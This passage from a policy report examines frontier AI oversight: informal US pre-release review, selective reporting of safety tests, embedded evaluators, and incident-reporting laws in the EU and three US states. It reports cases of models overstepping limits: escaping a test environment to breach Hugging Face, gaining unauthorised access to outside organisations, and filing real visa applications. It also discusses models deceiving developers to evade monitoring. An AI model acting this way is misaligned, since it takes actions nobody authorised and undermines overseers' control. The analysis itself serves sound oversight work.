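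Critics say these events have in effect created a licensing system. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, argues that a programme is not really voluntary when companies have seen what may happen to those that displease the government. It accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but warns that a president could use the same methods to favour a company in which he had invested, or to give one political party early access to a model. On the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also says the order creates an involuntary preapproval system in practice. Jessica Ji, a CSET analyst quoted by Gao, calls the arrangement "soft compliance" because a developer cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security.

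The government says the framework is voluntary, and the order disclaims any mandatory licence. A defender could add that the June directive used a separate law, applied to two named models after one was already on sale, and ended within three weeks. A defender could also point out that OpenAI agreed to a request it could have refused. Just Security supports part of this defence, arguing that a compulsory permit system would quickly fail in court without a statute behind it.

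The defence is right about the text of the order but less convincing about what happened in June. Between 26 June and 8 July, OpenAI wanted to release a model widely, waited for the government and went ahead once it had approval. For OpenAI, this worked like a licence. Courts offer little protection, because a company that complies with an informal request has no order to challenge. But the OpenAI case predates the framework by a few weeks. While the terms remain secret, outsiders cannot judge whether companies have been able to decline a review since August.

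Some supporters of oversight would keep the testing but change the law that governs it. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* notes that the order rejects licensing but still creates a government benchmark for dangerous ability, which any workable mandatory system would need. A statute could set public deadlines, require reasons for a refusal and allow appeals.

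### Trade secrets, security and selective reporting

Detailed test results, like early notice of a training run, could leak to rivals or foreign spies. They can also endanger the public directly, because a full record of testing whether a model can help make biological weapons might include the questions that got past its safeguards and the answers it gave.

The EU deals with this by giving officials more information than the public. The AI Office normally receives the Model Report without redactions, and the Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets. Anyone can read the documents that California requires developers to publish, so developers may redact them to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the unredacted versions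 for five years. These requirements are useful, but nobody outside the company routinely compares the two versions.

Secrecy also makes selective reporting easier. Suppose a model has a dangerous hacking ability, and its developer runs three tests, each with an independent 60% chance of revealing it. If the developer reports all three results, officials will see at least one warning about 94% of the time (1 − 0.4³). If the developer can choose which result to report, it can accurately report a reassuring one about 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³).

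California's ban on materially misleading statements might cover a deliberate choice like this, but officials would first have to learn that the other tests existed. The Code's random samples make it harder to misrepresent a test in the Model Report, but they do not reveal tests the provider left out. A developer can also avoid bad results by not testing. CSIS cites a 2025 index in which only three of seven companies reported substantive tests for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism.

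### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

An outside evaluator who works within the company could notice missing tests. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared these staff to the examiners that American bank regulators station inside large banks. It cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

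METR's first results show why both the access and the redactions matter. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. METR also found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, so a government that relied on that report alone would have underestimated it too.

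But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers can see METR's conclusion but cannot check the reasoning behind it, so they have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. That is an improvement, because METR has less to gain from a reassuring answer. The case also shows that "narrow" redactions can remove much of the evidence when the most sensitive facts are also the most relevant.

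OpenAI described its own arrangement in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire each work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays. The scope affects what they examine, and a delay could matter more than a redaction if a finding concerned a model about to be released.

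These are private arrangements, whereas a bank examiner works for the regulator and reports to it in full. A law could bring the AI evaluators closer to that by requiring companies to give an authority the unredacted version of any outside assessment. Anthropic's reason for redacting would then be much weaker, because disclosure to an authority that keeps trade secrets confidential would not help rival developers. The Commission can probably already request such a report from a provider under Article 91 if it needs the report to check compliance. SB 53 gives California no comparable power, and its rules on justifying redactions apply only to documents the law requires developers to publish.

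## Reporting incidents

Safety tests do not find every danger, so the EU and the three states also require developers to report certain incidents. By July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted such requirements for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California's requirement took effect in January 2026.

### What counts as an incident

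The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report "serious incidents". Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 73 Serious Incident Reporting Deployer Guide* summarises the definition in Article 3(49), which covers events that lead directly or indirectly to:

- death or serious damage to health
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
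- serious damage to property or the environment

All four are harms that have already happened. The Commission's draft guidance requires reports of interference with fundamental rights only when it is significant and large-scale, and gives discriminatory recruitment software as an example, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. The guidance was written for high-risk systems, so it applies to general-purpose models only by analogy.

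The Code of Practice, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, adds serious cybersecurity breaches to the four harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident. These breaches include cyberattacks and the theft of model weights, whether by an outsider or by the model itself. This may go further than the Act. The Code gives the Act's definitions priority over its own, so a company could argue that a breach is not a serious incident if it caused none of the four harms.

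The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) defines a "critical safety incident" as any of these events:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

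New York uses the same definition. The table applies the definitions to four events that cause no deaths or injuries. Only the fourth can be a near miss, which the Code defines as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not.

| Event | EU Code | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| A spy copies the weights | Report as a cybersecurity breach | No report |
| A model breaks into another company's network and does limited damage | Report as a cybersecurity breach | No report, unless it also deceived its developer as described above |
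| A model hides its actions from its developer during ordinary work | No report for this alone | Report if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
| A model tries to attack a power station, but a firewall stops it | Probably no separate report | No report, unless it also deceived its developer as described above |

Under the Code, near misses are mainly background information for reports on serious incidents. If a company finds a pattern of near misses that seems connected to a serious incident, it must include the pattern in its report.

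The first version of New York's RAISE Act would have covered many more near misses. The bill text published by the New York State Senate counted certain events as safety incidents if they provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". One such event was a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. The legislature dropped this test from the final law.

### Deadlines and contents

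| Rules | Event | Time limit | Clock starts when the developer | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | becomes aware of its model's involvement | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | as above | as above |
| EU Code | Death | 10 days | as above | as above |
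| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days | as above | as above |
| California | Any critical safety incident | 15 days | discovers the incident | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York | Any critical safety incident | 72 hours | determines that it happened, or has enough facts for a reasonable belief that it did | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
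| Illinois | Any critical safety incident | 72 hours | has enough facts for a reasonable belief that it happened | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| All three states | An incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | discovers the danger | A suitable authority, such as the police |

The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) sets out the New York rules. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) and Wilson Sonsini describe the Illinois rules. The Code allows more time in exceptional circumstances.

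The start of a reporting period can matter as much as its length. Suppose a model made by Tarnbrook, the invented San Francisco company, escapes its control in March 2028 and disrupts a clinic's network, injuring a patient. By 9 a.m. on 3 March, engineers have logs that point clearly to the model. An internal inquiry confirms it on 8 March. In New York and Illinois, the report would be due by 9 a.m. on 6 March, because the logs support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Under the EU's five-day limit for breaches, it would be due on 8 March. In California it would be due on 18 March, or on 23 March if Tarnbrook could show that it "discovered" the incident only when the inquiry ended. SB 53 does not define discovery, so a slow inquiry might give a company more time to report.

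California and New York ask for very little information. Their reporting forms must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer may file an amended report if it learns more, but does not have to.

The Code calls for much more. The first report must identify the model, the harm, the victims and the chain of events. It must also describe the evidence that the model was involved, the company's response and any action it recommends to the authorities. The company must update the report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then send a final report that analyzes the root cause within 60 days of the resolution. An incident counts as resolved once the company has taken corrective measures, so the company has some control over when the final report is due.

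The public will see little of what incident reports contain. California and New York exempt the reports from their public records laws and require annual summaries of anonymised, combined information instead. The California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the state's first summary as due on 1 January 2027, and New York's is due a year later. Because there are so few frontier developers, officials may have to leave out most of the useful detail to keep a company anonymous. In the EU, the Code of Practice does not require anyone to publish incident reports, and the AI Act's confidentiality rules protect them.

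### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data sets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the agents responsible ran on two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). The models had left their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and gained unauthorised access to part of Hugging Face's infrastructure.

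California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The wording of SB 53 suggests why. No death or injury is publicly known, and nothing suggests damage close to $1 billion, so only the provision on deception could have applied. Its exception for tests might not have exempted OpenAI, because the evaluation tested hacking, not deception of OpenAI. But officials would have needed evidence that the models had deceived the company to get around its controls, and escaping a test environment does not necessarily involve deception.

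The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force. New York's would probably have led to the same result, since its definition is identical. The first version of the RAISE Act might well have required a report, because the models did something nobody had asked for that showed a dangerous ability.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) says that the incident was reportable in the EU and that OpenAI disclosed it to the AI Office. However, a lead member of the European Parliament complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI contacted the AI Office only after publishing, or if the AI Office did not tell Parliament. Under the Code's limit for cybersecurity breaches, OpenAI had five days to report the incident after learning that its models were involved. The report was due on 21 July, the day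 OpenAI went public, if it learned this on 16 July, and sooner if it learned earlier.

Bastians and Herbosch warn that future incidents of this kind may not be reportable. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raises doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape a test. One likely reason is that the Act excludes research and development. GPT-5.6 Sol was already a product, but an incident involving only unreleased models would be harder to fit under the Act. The Code is clearer because it requires signatories to report incidents throughout a model's lifecycle, including before release.

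The Commission could not yet enforce these rules in July, but it has since taken more interest. In October, its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen disclosed that the AI Office had sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the Hugging Face breach and a separate case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The office had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report.

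In a later case, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on a security incident known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* presents this as a failure to follow the rules, but notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before it has to be reported. Without a ruling on severity, it is hard to tell whether OpenAI broke the law.

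### Actual harm or near misses

If an authority hears only about harm, it may get no warning at all. Suppose each escape from a test environment has an independent 2% chance of causing serious harm. The chance that n escapes all pass harmlessly is

(1 − 0.02)^n

Under a rule based on harm, there would be about a 67% chance that officials had received no reports after 20 escapes, even though escapes had become common.

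A case that Anthropic disclosed in October shows how hard it is to define a reportable incident. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, none of which the department processed. The episode probably did not meet the EU or California definitions, but it showed that a model in testing could act on a live government website without anyone intending it.

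The White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded with a broader demand that developers immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It put a senior defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a process. Three federal agencies then published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and other work. Congress has not passed a law to back the demand, and at the end of November companies still decided how, when and what to report, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

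The main objection to requiring reports of near misses is that there would be too many. Almost any failed safeguard "could have" led to harm, and a company that tests its models aggressively will find many such failures. A law could avoid most of these reports by listing specific events, such as a model reaching an outside system without permission or someone copying its weights. These events are easier to recognise than a "materially increased" risk, and officials would not have to wait for an injury before receiving a report.

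### Who should report

A developer knows the most about its model but also has the most to lose from reporting an incident. Victims have less reason to stay silent. Hugging Face, for example, went public five days before OpenAI did. But a victim may not know which model was involved, or that AI was involved at all. Reports from both are most useful together, because officials can match a developer's account of an escape with a victim's account of a break-in.

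California and New York allow members of the public to report critical safety incidents, but their agencies are required to review only the reports from developers. The Code asks companies to tell users and other businesses about any direct reporting channels, and to look for incidents in police reports, the media and social media. These outside sources matter most for models with downloadable weights.

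### One report or several

From January, a company could have to report an incident that meets every definition to five bodies, one each in California, New York and the EU, and two in Illinois. In the EU, other laws can also apply to the same incident. If it exposes personal data, for example, the company may have to notify a data protection authority separately.

California and New York each let a state agency accept a federal reporting standard in place of the state's own if the federal one is at least substantially equivalent. A company that chooses the federal standard breaks state law if it does not meet it, so even voluntary federal guidance could become binding if a state agency accepted it. New York would still receive a copy of each report, but California's law does not require one, so its officials might have to rely on the federal government to pass reports on.

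A single form with common questions would save work, and each authority could still receive it directly. The differing definitions are a harder problem, because a company would still have to decide, often within three days, which authorities were entitled to the form.

### Sorting and following up reports

An agency first has to find out whether the danger is continuing. Then it needs to know whether other developers' models could fail in the same way, since warning those developers may prevent more harm than issuing a fine. California still has to decide how to sort incident information, according to Singer, Bateman and colleagues. The state's short form will not help much, because it has no specific questions about the cause or what the company has done to stop the problem.

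California's emergency office can pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security. SB 53 does not give the office the power to demand logs or question engineers. The EU's AI Office can request more information, as it did from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Neither system guarantees an independent investigation. GovAI notes that the EU rules do not require one. It also notes that the public learned of recent incidents from researchers, government evaluators and the companies involved, not from mandatory reports. Voluntary investigations followed some of these incidents and produced useful lessons, but their limited scope left important questions open. Under the Code, the company analyses the root cause itself, so officials may receive a thorough report that is still wrong about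 the company's own mistakes.

Investigators also need records from before the incident. The Code warns that companies may lose or overwrite relevant information before they realise what has happened, and requires them to track it in advance and keep their documentation for at least five years. SB 53 has no comparable rule for incident records, so a Californian developer could report an escape on time but no longer have the logs needed to explain it.
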